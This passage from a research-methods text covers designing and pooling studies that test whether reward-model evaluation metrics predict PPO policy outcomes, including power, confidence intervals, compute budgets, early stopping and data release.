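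If the true correlation between measured scores is 0.6, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting it. If it does, the team could claim that the metric predicts PPO results for this policy better than chance, but couldn't say whether the relationship is weak or strong. Adding best-of-16 results for 100 models would narrow the interval to about 0.31 to 0.79 if those results correlate at 0.8 with PPO results. The interval would be wider if some models were related. For example, if the 20 models were ten pairs with the intraclass correlations assumed earlier, they would count as about 13 models, and the interval without best-of-16 results would be 0.07 to 0.87.

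With 80,000 GPU-hours, a team can train policies with 20 reward models in each of four setups, repeat the training for two of the models in each setup, and use the results to finalize the metric. It then records a predicted ranking of 12 new reward models in a fifth setup before training policies with them. These 100 runs take 76,800 GPU-hours, which leaves enough for four control runs or replacements for failed runs.

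If sampling errors correlate at 0.5 between setups, the interval for the average correlation over the first four setups is 0.31 to 0.79. This is no narrower than the interval from the 5,000-hour plan, because the number of reward models has not increased. The extra compute allows larger policies and a more general claim. With 12 new reward models, a one-sided test has about 80% power if the true correlation is 0.7. A significant result would support the claim that the metric predicts the order of new reward models in a setup it has not been tuned on. An observed correlation of 0.6 would be significant, but its interval would be wide, from 0.04 to 0.87.

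### When to stop

A team can save money by checking results partway through, but stopping as soon as the correlation becomes significant raises the false positive rate. If the team checks once halfway and once at the end, each at the 5% level, a useless metric passes about 8% of the time. With four equally spaced checks, that rises to about 13%. A threshold of 2.9% at each of two checks keeps the overall rate at 5%.

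Stopping a study early because the metric looks unpromising doesn't create false positives. In the 20,000-hour plan, the team could stop if the correlation among the first ten reward models is zero or negative. The team would then stop half the time if the metric were useless, saving at least 7,680 GPU-hours, and only about 3% of the time if its true correlation were 0.6. The first ten models must include some from every band, which the team can ensure by randomizing the training order within bands.

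Stopping the runs that look worst after 30 steps would be a mistake, because rankings can reverse later. If a policy collapses completely, the team can stop its run to save compute, but it should define collapse beforehand and keep the poor score in the analysis.

### Pooling results from several laboratories

Laboratories that can each complete about a dozen runs can learn more by combining their correlations. To do this, a researcher transforms each correlation to Fisher's scale, averages the results with weights equal to each laboratory's number of reward models minus 3, and converts the average back to a correlation. If three laboratories each test 12 different reward models and find correlations of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, the combined correlation is 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.76.

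This interval is valid only if the true correlation is the same in every laboratory. If the correlation varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 0.3 on Fisher's scale, the interval for the average correlation widens to 0.11–0.81. Adding a fourth laboratory would then narrow the interval more than adding reward models at the same three.

Separate studies may also include the same popular reward models, so it is better to pool individual results than published correlations. An analyst can then identify shared models and lineages. If every laboratory includes the same two or three reward models, the analyst can also estimate how much differences between setups change the results.

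Each study should release:

- the exact version, base model and preference data of every reward model, with the rule used to select it
- its metric score on every test item, and its raw scores on a common set of responses
- the settings, seed, GPU-hours and KL divergence of every run, including failed runs and controls
- the policy's score on every test prompt at each checkpoint, with the responses and the judge's version
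- the trained policies or adapters
- the registered plan and every metric the team tried.

Other researchers can use released raw scores on a common set of responses to calculate new metrics and reward variance. They can apply a different judge to released responses, and they can run new tests or use PoEM with released policies. An 8-billion-parameter policy is about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, so storing all 26 from the 20,000-hour plan would take about 416 gigabytes.

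Later studies need far less compute when they can reuse released policy results. Scoring the 17 reward models from the RewardBench 2 experiment on a new benchmark of similar size would take a little over 2 GPU-hours, compared with 13,056 for new PPO runs. A promising metric would still need to be confirmed on new models. Laboratories could share that work by keeping some policy results private until other teams have submitted their predictions.
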